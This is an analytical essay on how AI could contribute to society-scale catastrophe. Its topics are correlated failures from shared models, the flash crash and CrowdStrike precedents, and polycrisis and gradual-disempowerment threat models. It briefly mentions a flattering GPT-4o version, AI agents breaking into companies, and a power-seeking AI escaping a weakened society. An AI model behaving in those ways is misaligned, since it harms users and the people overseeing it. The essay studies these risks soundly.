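| | Independent failures | One tenth from a shared fault |
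|---|---|---|
| A given institution fails | 1% of days | 1% of days |
| At least one fails | 9.6% of days | 8.7% of days |
| All ten fail | Once in 10²⁰ days | Once in 1,000 days |

No single institution looks less reliable. The city has slightly fewer days with a failure, about 32 a year instead of 35, because some failures now coincide. A regulator who inspects the institutions one at a time would find nothing wrong. The regulator might also miss the problem in three years of citywide records, since the shared fault has a one in three chance of not occurring in that time.

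The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the harm differs. If one of ten equally busy hospitals closes, the other nine each take about 11 percent more patients. If all ten close, there is no other hospital to take the patients.

### Two firms and one algorithm

Sharing an algorithm can lead to worse decisions even when the algorithm doesn't malfunction. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own staff or a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

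If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second usually gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own staff instead, they would assess the remaining applicants afresh, and their top choice can be better on average even if they are slightly less accurate than the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that an algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to gain by adopting it, whatever the other does, and yet leave both worse off than if neither had used it. Each firm's better choice leaves weaker applicants for its rival. The proof needs two conditions:

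- When two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top choice in either ranking is still better on average than the runner-up in the same ranking.
- The firm that hires second does better when the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

Later work suggests that the loss is usually small. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if firms choose rationally whether to adopt the shared technology, the loss can only be modest. In its simulations, a shared score also worked much better when it averaged many separate assessments. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in its hiring model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

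This dispute is about the average quality of decisions in normal times, so it has little bearing on what happens when a shared system breaks. The point about incentives is more relevant to the risk of catastrophe. A bank acts sensibly when it picks the most reliable supplier, even if every other bank has already picked the same one.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Institutions could protect themselves by using models from different companies. This works well against outages, since one company's servers can keep running when another's fail, but less well against wrong answers, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

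*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or basic design, and when both were more accurate. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that move together perfectly. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the errors are of similar size, averaging the answers of *n* forecasters leaves this share of the error variance:

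share left = (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) ÷ *n*

Averaging the three models' answers leaves 85 percent of the variance, compared with 47 percent for three people whose answers have a correlation of 0.2. Asking all three models therefore reduces the variance about as much as asking 1.2 independent ones.

Taking a vote among several models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, lower than the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

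Some of this agreement may be due to the questions, since a tempting wrong answer could mislead lawyers too. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing how often each pair of models chooses the same wrong answer to a question with how often other models choose it. Exam results don't measure how often banks or hospitals would fail together, but they are a good reason not to rely on one model to check another.

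### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Simple trading programs drove the flash crash of 2010, and a faulty software update caused the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. These are the two best-known precedents for correlated failure, and modern AI did not cause either of them.

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because of bad economic news from Europe. That afternoon, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the US futures regulator, says the markets then "went into shock".

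The program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but kept only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Meanwhile, orders to buy the futures fell from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

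The S&P 500 was down 1.8 percent at 2:00 p.m., 4.4 percent at 2:40 and 8.6 percent soon after 2:45, according to slides from the US market regulator, the SEC (2010). Traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the fall from futures to shares, and a few shares sold for one cent each.

The rebound began when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused futures trading for five seconds. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index had fallen nearly 1,000 points but closed only 348 points down. The Nasdaq exchange cancelled trades at prices more than 60 percent away from the market, but people who had sold at slightly less extreme prices kept their losses.

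The trading programs failed together because they were all reacting to the same market, not because they shared a supplier. AI trading agents could fail together for the same reason. The Bank of England is testing whether they would herd, or all buy or sell at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

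CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs in the core of Windows, so an error in it can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company released an update with a mismatch in the number of input fields, an error its checking software had missed. The update was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

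Withdrawing the update did not help computers that had already installed it. Many crashed every time they started, so technicians had to repair them by hand. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

Television stations went off air, airlines cancelled flights and hospitals cancelled appointments. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at about a third of the 2,200 or so American hospitals whose networks they checked, though CrowdStrike disputes their method. Delta Air Lines claims the outage cost it $500 million, according to This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages*. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

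The number of Falcon installations online had returned to more than 97 percent of its usual level by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

The outage did so much damage because CrowdStrike's customers included many large institutions, which all received the update within about an hour. Sending it to a few customers first would have exposed the error with much less damage. An AI company can also change how thousands of customers' software behaves in one day by replacing the model behind its service, unless those customers have arranged to stay on an older version.

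### Shared AI in finance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, has looked for this kind of dependence on AI. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) concludes that dependence on a supplier is most dangerous when firms need it for critical work, few others offer the service, and switching is hard. The report found limited use of generative AI for critical work and little evidence that AI was making markets move together. But few regulators had data on this, so any effect would have been easy to miss.

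British surveys suggest that dependence on a few suppliers is growing. The 2024 figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and the 2026 figures come from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems supplied by other companies | 33% | 39% |
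| Top three providers' share of cloud computing | 73% | 79% |
| Top three providers' share of models | 44% | 54% |

Some of the change may only reflect differences in the surveys' respondents and the scope of their questions, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns. Most firms using agents still leave decisions to people, and only 2 percent of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. A model failure today would therefore slow many firms down but rarely move money by itself.

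Many firms already have access to a second supplier. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found in a worldwide survey that 76 percent of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57 percent Google's and 35 percent Anthropic's. These figures add up to 168 percent, so many firms must use more than one supplier. But a second supplier helps only if the firm can switch to it, and Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority of British firms had tested their exit plans.

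The Bank of England became more concerned during 2026. In April, its financial policy committee said that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, Insurance Journal reported. By November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat, partly because shared technologies and providers were linking firms more closely. The report still judged the British financial system resilient.

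A shared model could also do damage without an outage. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. Lenders might then make similar bad loans for years and suffer the losses at the same time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks and rating agencies made a similar shared mistake by assuming that US house prices would not fall nationwide. Pausing the market could not have undone the resulting losses, because lenders had already paid out the loans.

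### What would make recovery slow

Recovery was quick in 2010 because the crash hadn't destroyed anything that companies owned. Traders could see that a large company's shares were worth more than a cent, so buyers came back. In 2024 the affected computers were undamaged, CrowdStrike soon knew the cause, and over 99 percent of Windows machines still worked. Staff could also manage without some of the affected computers. At airports in India, for example, they wrote boarding passes by hand.

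People who rely on AI can lose the skill to work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The drop appeared within months, though other changes at the clinics could explain part of it.

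Even skilled staff can't take over from a failed system if there are too few of them. Imagine a benefits office where software handles every claim and the remaining staff could process only 5 percent of them. A ten-day outage would leave a backlog of 9.5 days' worth of claims. If the repaired software could handle 10 percent more claims than arrive each day, clearing the backlog would take 95 days.

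An office in that position might also keep using a model it knew to be faulty, because switching it off would be worse. UK Finance, the banking trade body, notes that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority now expects firms to keep fallback options and understand their reliance on any single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

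Repairs take longer when the people doing them depend on services that have also failed. In July 2022 a faulty change to the network of Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, cut off more than 12 million customers for about a day. Debit card payments failed across the country, and Rogers' engineers struggled to reach one another because their phones used the same network.

Failures may take longest to correct when nobody recognises that they are shared. A plausible wrong answer is harder to notice than a crashed computer. Errors in Horizon, an accounting system used in thousands of British Post Office branches, created false cash shortfalls. Courts convicted more than 900 branch managers between 1999 and 2015, many on the basis of Horizon's figures. Helpline staff had told some of them that nobody else was having the problem.

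### Whether it could reach the scale of a war

A shared software failure in peacetime is unlikely to kill millions of people. About 5 million people die worldwide in an average month, so an extra million would be a 20 percent rise. For a failure to cause that many deaths, hospitals in many countries would have to depend on the same system for urgent treatment and be unable to work without it. Hospitals do not depend on existing AI in this way, although wider use could bring some health services closer to doing so without any new breakthrough.

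Even a severe financial crisis might not kill enough people to count as a society-scale catastrophe. Mahiben Maruthappu and colleagues (2016) linked the 2008 crisis to about 260,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries. But the economist Christopher Ruhm found that overall death rates in the United States had tended to fall when unemployment rose.

Shared errors could be more dangerous in military intelligence. Two allied governments might use different models to check a false report of an imminent attack. If both models mistakenly accepted the report, officials could take their agreement as independent confirmation. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But a war could begin before anyone discovered the error, and correcting the software afterwards would not end the fighting.

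## How separate harms could combine

Institutions that share no software can still make each other's failures worse. A ransomware attack does more damage to a hospital that is already full of epidemic patients, and an epidemic is harder to stop in a country where people don't believe the health ministry. Several harms from AI could therefore add up to a catastrophe even if none of them would cause one alone.

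Four papers develop this idea, but they assume very different levels of AI capability. All four are about existential catastrophe, which is more severe than a disaster on the scale of a world war.

### Four accounts

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen assume the least about what AI can do. Their paper came out a few months before ChatGPT, and the routes to catastrophe it traces don't depend on hypothetical future abilities. Their diagram links AI to known dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change through things it already affects, including social media, cybersecurity and relations between states. Some effects make every danger worse. For example, polarised politicians find it harder to pass laws against any threat, and an arms race diverts money and attention from the other dangers.

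The diagram does not show how strong each link is. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank AI's effects by how many sources of risk each one bears on. Tension between states comes first because it bears on five of the six, while state surveillance bears on only one, a lasting repressive regime. They rightly call this ranking highly uncertain, since one strong link can matter more than five weak ones.

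*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how many smaller disruptions from AI could add up to a catastrophe. They would gradually weaken the economy, politics and other systems that people depend on, until an event that a healthier society would have survived caused an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this risk "accumulative". Most writing on the subject concerns what she calls "decisive" catastrophes, in which a superintelligent machine abruptly destroys or cripples civilisation.

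Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth, and fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left the public too divided to restore order, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

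Bales (2025) makes a similar argument in three steps in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse.

1. AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment.
2. The harms interact, so together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total is large enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

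For the second step, Bales focuses on harms that weaken a society's ability to deal with other harms. Inequality can turn people against the state, and people rich enough to pay for private hospitals and guarded homes may see little reason to act. Repeated emergencies can exhaust hospitals, ministries and the public. Disinformation can stop people from agreeing on what is wrong.

The third step could happen in several ways. A few people or countries might gain extreme and lasting power, or competition might push institutions to hand most of their decisions to AI. A weakened society might also fail to stop a power-seeking AI system that a healthy society would have stopped. Bales assumes that power is divided among many human institutions at the start and that people can keep up with the pace of change. But he also assumes that AI improves rapidly and equals or exceeds people at many tasks.

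*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, relies most heavily on further progress in AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need human participation. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and workers receive about 60 percent of national income, so companies have to employ people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, these institutions would have less reason to serve people.

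The loss of influence would spread from one institution to another. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the profit on lobbying, and the resulting laws could make replacement even more profitable. In the worst case, people could no longer secure food or land, even though no machine had rebelled and nobody had planned the outcome.

### If AI stopped improving

| Account | AI it assumes | What remains if abilities stay fixed |
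|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Systems of 2022 and others already on the way | Nearly all of it |
| Kasirzadeh | AI in almost every part of life by 2040 | Slow weakening followed by a trigger, but not machines that run and maintain themselves |
| Bales | Rapid improvement, with AI better than people at many tasks | Several harms and their interaction, with a much weaker third step |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | AI that can replace people in almost every role | Institutions' influence on one another, but not the near-total replacement of people |

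Some of the progress that Bales assumed has already happened. When he finished his paper in February 2025, he described language models' hacking abilities as rudimentary. Agents have since broken into several companies without direction, so his argument no longer relies on a forecast for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

Mass unemployment still depends, at least partly, on AI more capable than today's. Existing AI could cost many more people their jobs as its use spreads, but it cannot do most physical work, and Bales notes that new kinds of work may replace the old. If most people keep their jobs, the argument that inequality will break the bond between citizens and the state is much weaker, and so is the economic argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper's political argument still applies in a limited form, because software can replace some informers but not police, soldiers or taxpayers.

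It is easier to argue that harms could combine into a society-scale catastrophe than into an existential one, because the argument doesn't have to show that the damage would be permanent. That is the hardest claim to support. For example, a collapse that killed 10 million people would be a society-scale catastrophe even if society recovered fully within 20 years, but it would not meet Kasirzadeh's definition of an existential catastrophe, which requires that recovery be impossible.

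A bigger obstacle is how much the harms would have to worsen one another. If AI contributed to ten disasters that would each have killed 5,000 people on their own, their interaction would have to multiply the total of 50,000 deaths by 20 to reach a million. But if one of the disasters were an epidemic that would have killed 5 million people anyway, making it 20 percent deadlier would add a million deaths. Combined harms are therefore most likely to reach society scale by worsening a danger that is already large, which is how Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe AI's role.

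### From distrust to deaths in an epidemic

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, and separately Bales, argue that false information and distrust could weaken the response to an emergency. Neither paper measures the effect, but research on COVID-19 allows a rough check. In that case, the effect would occur if misleading posts in a feed persuaded people to decide against a vaccine, leading to deaths that the vaccine would have prevented.

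There is good evidence that feeds spread misleading posts about vaccines. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) studied vaccine posts that Americans saw on Facebook in early 2021. Fact-checkers had not flagged most of the posts that did the most harm as false. A *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination reached nearly 55 million people, and users saw it more than six times as often as all the flagged posts combined. The story was accurate, but it suggested a danger that the facts didn't establish. A journalist wrote it without AI, and the study did not test how far it would have spread in an unranked feed.

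The next link is from seeing such posts to refusing a vaccine. Sahil Loomba and colleagues (2021) showed some of their 8,000 participants in Britain and the United States false posts about COVID-19 vaccines, and the rest factual ones. The false posts reduced the share who said they would definitely accept a vaccine by about 6 percentage points. Participants answered immediately after seeing the posts, so the study doesn't show what they did months later. Allen and colleagues combined experiments of this kind with data on what people had seen. They estimated that sceptical posts that were not marked as false lowered the intention to get vaccinated by about 2.3 percentage points per American Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for posts that were marked.

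For the last link, researchers at the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, estimated that vaccines prevented more than 3 million deaths in the United States in two years. About 80 percent of Americans received at least one dose. If vaccination had fallen by 2.3 points across the whole population, and everyone benefited equally, the extra deaths would be:

3 million × 2.3 ÷ 80 ≈ 86,000

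The real figure is probably lower than 86,000, because not all Americans use Facebook, some people who hesitated got vaccinated later, and older people, who had the most to gain from the vaccine, were also the most willing to take it. AI's share would be smaller still, because newspapers and television carried the same stories. Even 86,000 would have to be almost 12 times as large to reach a million. A deadlier disease could raise the toll, but it would probably also frighten more people into accepting the vaccine.

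Comparisons between countries suggest a larger effect. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) examined 177 countries and territories and found fewer COVID-19 infections where people trusted their government and one another. If trust caused the difference, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in government would have cut infections by about 13 percent. Doing the same for trust in other people would have cut them by about 40 percent. But trust may not be the cause, since a well-run country may both earn trust and control disease. Danes also trusted one another long before social media. The study suggests how much harm could follow if AI destroyed trust, but it doesn't show that AI is doing so.

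A cyberattack could make the epidemic worse. In May 2021, during the pandemic, criminals locked the computers of Ireland's health service. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper, although vaccinations continued. Restoring the systems took about four months. The attack came after Ireland's worst wave of infections had passed. Bales points out that British hospitals had little spare capacity at the peaks of the pandemic, when a similar attack would have left doctors with far fewer places to send patients.

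Each link in this chain has some evidence behind it, but nobody has measured the whole chain in a single emergency. The available numbers support a claim of tens of thousands of extra deaths in a large country much better than a claim of millions.

### Damage and repair

A society also recovers between shocks, so the outcome depends on whether repair keeps up with damage. Imagine a score for resilience that starts at 100. Each year various harms take away 8 points, and repairs such as new laws, better software and rebuilt trust restore 5. The score falls by 3 a year:

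resilience after *n* years = 100 − 3*n*

A society collapses if it suffers a shock larger than its remaining score. Now suppose people notice the decline and, after year five, increase repair to 8 points a year.

| Year | Repair stays at 5 | Repair rises to 8 after year five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 85 | 85 |
| 10 | 70 | 85 |
| 15 | 55 | 85 |
| 20 | 40 | 85 |
| After a shock of 50 in year 20 | Collapse | 35 |

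The harms are the same in both cases, and so is the shock. Only the response differs.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how sensitive such a forecast is to the amount and timing of repair. Raising repair from 5 points to 6 after year five would leave a score of 55 in year 20, enough to survive the shock, although the score would be too low by year 23. Waiting until year 16 to raise repair to 8 would also work, because the score would stay at 52. A forecast of collapse therefore depends on a small difference between two large quantities, damage and repair, and nobody can measure either well enough to know whether the score is rising or falling.

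### The resistance that gradual accounts leave out

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens harm but omit feedback that limits it. He aims this criticism mainly at Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment*. In his view, both treat people as passive while society moves towards disaster. In the model above, treating people as passive means keeping repair at 5 for 20 years, however bad things get.

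Real people interpret what is happening to them and organise. Jedlička cites the American film and television writers who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt the data that companies use to train models. Waging Nonviolence (2026), an activist publication, reports that unions including the Amazon Labor Union are securing protections in their contracts. Opposition also has many potential supporters. A Pew poll reported by Salon (2026) found that 40 percent of Americans expect AI to be bad for society and only 16 percent expect it to be good.

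Countries will also respond differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections and welfare systems may help it absorb job losses, while China's government can restrict AI by decree. These differences make a uniform worldwide decline less likely. This is a stronger argument against an existential catastrophe than against a society-scale one, because a collapse in one large country could kill millions even if the rest of the world coped.

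Jedlička's historical evidence shows that people resist new technology, but not that resistance repairs the damage. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 to protect their livelihoods. The government sent about 12,000 troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the factories kept their machines. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact. Workers in Britain did eventually gain shorter hours, safer factories and the vote, but much of this came decades later.

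The criticism also overstates how much the gradual accounts leave out. Kasirzadeh's graph of the path to collapse zigzags to show temporary recoveries during a general decline. She also describes citizens resisting surveillance and the government responding with more of it. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident could lead to careful regulation and that AI could make governments more capable. He sets these possibilities aside because he wants to know how things could go badly wrong. His approach is a reasonable way to study a danger, but it cannot show how likely the danger is.

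The best reply to Jedlička is that the same harms can damage a society's ability to repair itself. Kasirzadeh argues that this ability shrinks as disruptions build up. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it. For example, voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies enriched by AI would lobby the same state and pay to influence the same voters.

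Suppose the model's yearly repair equals 5 percent of the remaining resilience instead of a fixed 5 points. Repair still starts at 5 points, but it shrinks as resilience falls. The resilience score drops to 62 after ten years, 35 after 15 and less than 1 by year 20. A shock of 50 would cause collapse from year 13 onwards, rather than from year 17 as with fixed repair.

The main dispute is therefore whether repair grows or shrinks under pressure, and the answer differs from case to case. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of complaints. Australia took more than two years to act on a ruling against Robodebt, and detainees in Xinjiang had no court to appeal to. Jedlička's criticism is most convincing where courts, journalists and unions can force a change, while the reply to it is strongest where a government punishes people for reporting the problem, since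 repair may then stop altogether.

Jedlička warns against relying on past success. Societies have often escaped traps created by technology, but only those that survived can look back and conclude that such traps are escapable. Some harms also become clear only after people have come to depend on what causes them, as happened with fossil fuels and climate change.

### When the reaction does the damage

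Resistance can also be destructive. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect superhuman AI. These people may force governments to restrain AI before it does great harm. But he also considers revolution, counter-revolution and violent suppression possible, and doubts that anyone could predict which would happen. A failed revolt might strengthen those in power for decades.

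He compares AI with the printing press, which helped the ideas of the Reformation spread and may have contributed to the religious wars that followed. One of them, the Thirty Years' War, killed several million people in central Europe. Printing was at most one cause among many, since it didn't make princes fight over religion and territory. Still, the example shows how a technology could contribute to a society-scale catastrophe by stirring up conflict, even if it harms no one directly.

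Chapman similarly worries that AI could make governments, companies and universities act in ways that nobody understands, including the people who run them. People who feel helpless might then revolt against the machines and destroy systems they need to stay alive.

Something like this happened on a small scale in Britain in 2020, when a rumour spread on social media that 5G phone networks caused or worsened COVID-19. Arsonists attacked more than 70 phone masts. According to Vodafone, one of the masts served a temporary hospital for COVID-19 patients in Birmingham. The attackers thought they were protecting people from a dangerous technology, but they damaged a network that patients and ambulances relied on.

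A few people have already turned to violence over AI. According to The Week's *AI*, a 20-year-old man carrying an anti-AI manifesto allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later, police arrested two people for allegedly firing a gun outside the house. The magazine also mentions 13 shots fired into the home of an Indianapolis councilman.

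These are isolated crimes, and it is unclear how much they have in common. A columnist in The Spectator sees a broader hostility to modern life behind both the Indianapolis shooting and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The columnist also borrows journalist Jasmine Sun's term "AI populism" for the belief that AI is an elite conspiracy against ordinary people. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti tech violence* suggests that talk of the end of the world may be making such violence worse, because people who expect an apocalypse may be willing to take greater risks.

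Of the ways harms might combine, a violent backlash depends least on what AI can do. It depends on what people believe about AI and whom they blame for losing their jobs, so it could grow even if models never improved. To kill millions, though, it would have to cut off power or food across whole countries, or lead to a civil war. A rich country with a working police force is more likely to respond to attacks on data centres with arrests and closer surveillance.

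## Whether to describe such catastrophes in detail, and how likely they are

If talk of an AI apocalypse can push a few people towards violence, anyone who publishes a detailed story about one needs a good reason. Engineers and security planners have one, because they write such stories to find weaknesses before an accident exposes them or an enemy exploits them. But psychologists have found that detailed stories also distort people's sense of how likely a disaster is.

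### What detail adds

A vague warning such as "AI could tear society apart" may be true, but it is hard to check or act on because people don't know what to look for. Splitting Chapman's political-conflict scenario into steps showed that the weakest is the move from hostility to organised violence. Each step is also a place to intervene. For example, a social network can change how much weight it gives to replies, and the police can watch for armed groups that recruit online.

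The best-known official argument for imagining disasters comes from the 9/11 Commission, whose 2004 report concluded that the most important failure was "one of imagination". People had thought of using a plane as a weapon before the attacks. In 1994 Algerian militants hijacked an Air France plane, apparently to crash it in Paris, and Tom Clancy published a novel in which a pilot flies an airliner into the US Capitol. But the CIA's counterterrorism centre never analysed how terrorists might do this with a hijacked plane, so it did not treat suspicious students at flight schools as a warning sign.

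The Commission described a routine that intelligence agencies had developed after Pearl Harbor. Analysts imagine how an attack could happen, list the signs that would come before it, look for those signs, and prepare defences against the most dangerous possibilities. Clancy's novel covered only the first step, and a story about AI also needs someone to carry out the others. For example, one warning sign of automated repression would be a police force starting to detain people solely because software flagged them. Hindsight makes spotting such signs look easier than it was, because the Commission already knew which of many possible plots had mattered.

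Fiction has occasionally led to government action. In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. The film was wrong about many technical details, but it led Reagan to ask his top general whether such a thing could really happen. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory*, the general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than that. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

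Bales compares his account of interacting AI harms to NASA's planning for space missions. NASA looks for failures plausible enough to investigate or prevent, without trying to prove that a mission will fail, and Bales thinks AI deserves the same treatment.

Estimating the odds of a failure has been harder, even for NASA. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance that a chatbot starts a civil war is even harder to estimate, because nobody can run repeated trials on a country's politics the way engineers could test the shuttle's seals and engines.

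A pre-mortem, a method the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, is another way to search for weaknesses. At the start of a project, each team member imagines that the project has failed and writes down why. This makes it easier for people with doubts to speak up, because everyone has been asked to find problems.

The evidence for pre-mortems is encouraging but limited. Deborah Mitchell and colleagues (1989) found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain, though more reasons are not necessarily better ones. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) had students evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did.

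Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the Belfer Center's pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism was meant to help prevent an attack and, if prevention failed, to speed up an informed discussion afterwards so that the same thing would not happen again. Neither purpose requires the attack to be likely. A pre-mortem starts by assuming the disaster, so finding many causes for it is not evidence that it will happen.

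### Absurd stories and absurd history

Chapman made one of his scenarios deliberately absurd, as he admits in the next chapter. Readers who dismissed it as silly then have to ask which step is impossible. That is a fair challenge, because real catastrophes can sound just as silly in advance. In the 1840s Hong Xiuquan, who had repeatedly failed China's civil service examinations, began preaching that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His movement grew into the Taiping Rebellion, which killed at least 20 million people.

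Absurdity is weak evidence for or against a scenario, since almost nobody else who claimed to be related to God started a war. Deliberate absurdity may also lead readers to dismiss a well-supported step, such as the ranking of hostile posts, along with the ridiculous ones.

### How detail misleads

Adding a detail to a story often makes it feel more probable, but it can never make the story more probable, because the longer story requires everything in the shorter one plus something else. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) demonstrated this with professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations, and their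 average was 0.47 percent. The second group's estimate was higher even though an invasion of Poland is only one way a break in relations could come about.

The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the break easier to picture. A story about AI can have the same effect. "A cyberattack during a contested election leads to a massacre" may seem more likely than "a massacre happens", although it must be less likely.

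Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a persuasive reason. Before the 1976 American election, John Carroll (1978) had some people imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. Describing a catastrophe in detail can therefore keep readers from dismissing it because it is hard to picture, but it can also make them overestimate how likely it is.

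Long lists have a similar effect. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked some students what share of American deaths had natural causes, and the average answer was 58 percent. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, which added up to 73 percent. A reader who has just read about cyberattacks, epidemics, surveillance and accidental war may likewise give AI catastrophe a higher total probability than someone who thinks about it as a single possibility.

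A short list can also lead people to underestimate what it omits. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed one group a full diagram of reasons a car might not start, and another group a version with several major causes removed. The first group gave "all other problems" a share of about 8 percent. The second group should have given it 47 percent to account for the missing causes, but gave it only 14 percent. People who study a few famous AI scenarios may make the same mistake.

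The number of scenarios is weak evidence too. Chapman says writers have produced a few dozen reasonably plausible stories in which AI turns out badly and none in which it turns out well, and treats this as a reason to stop AI unless someone finds a safe path. But people worried about AI have looked much harder for disasters than for good outcomes, and hardly anyone writes detailed stories in which a society uses AI clumsily, passes some laws and carries on.

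Some writers also want to influence policy. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe ways AI might kill all or almost all people, and hope that publishing them will build public support for prevention. This is a legitimate aim, since governments rarely spend money on dangers voters have never heard of. But the scenario that wins the most support may not be the most likely. An expert in the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* warned that vivid books about superintelligence make the subject easy to discuss but don't show where the greatest risk lies.

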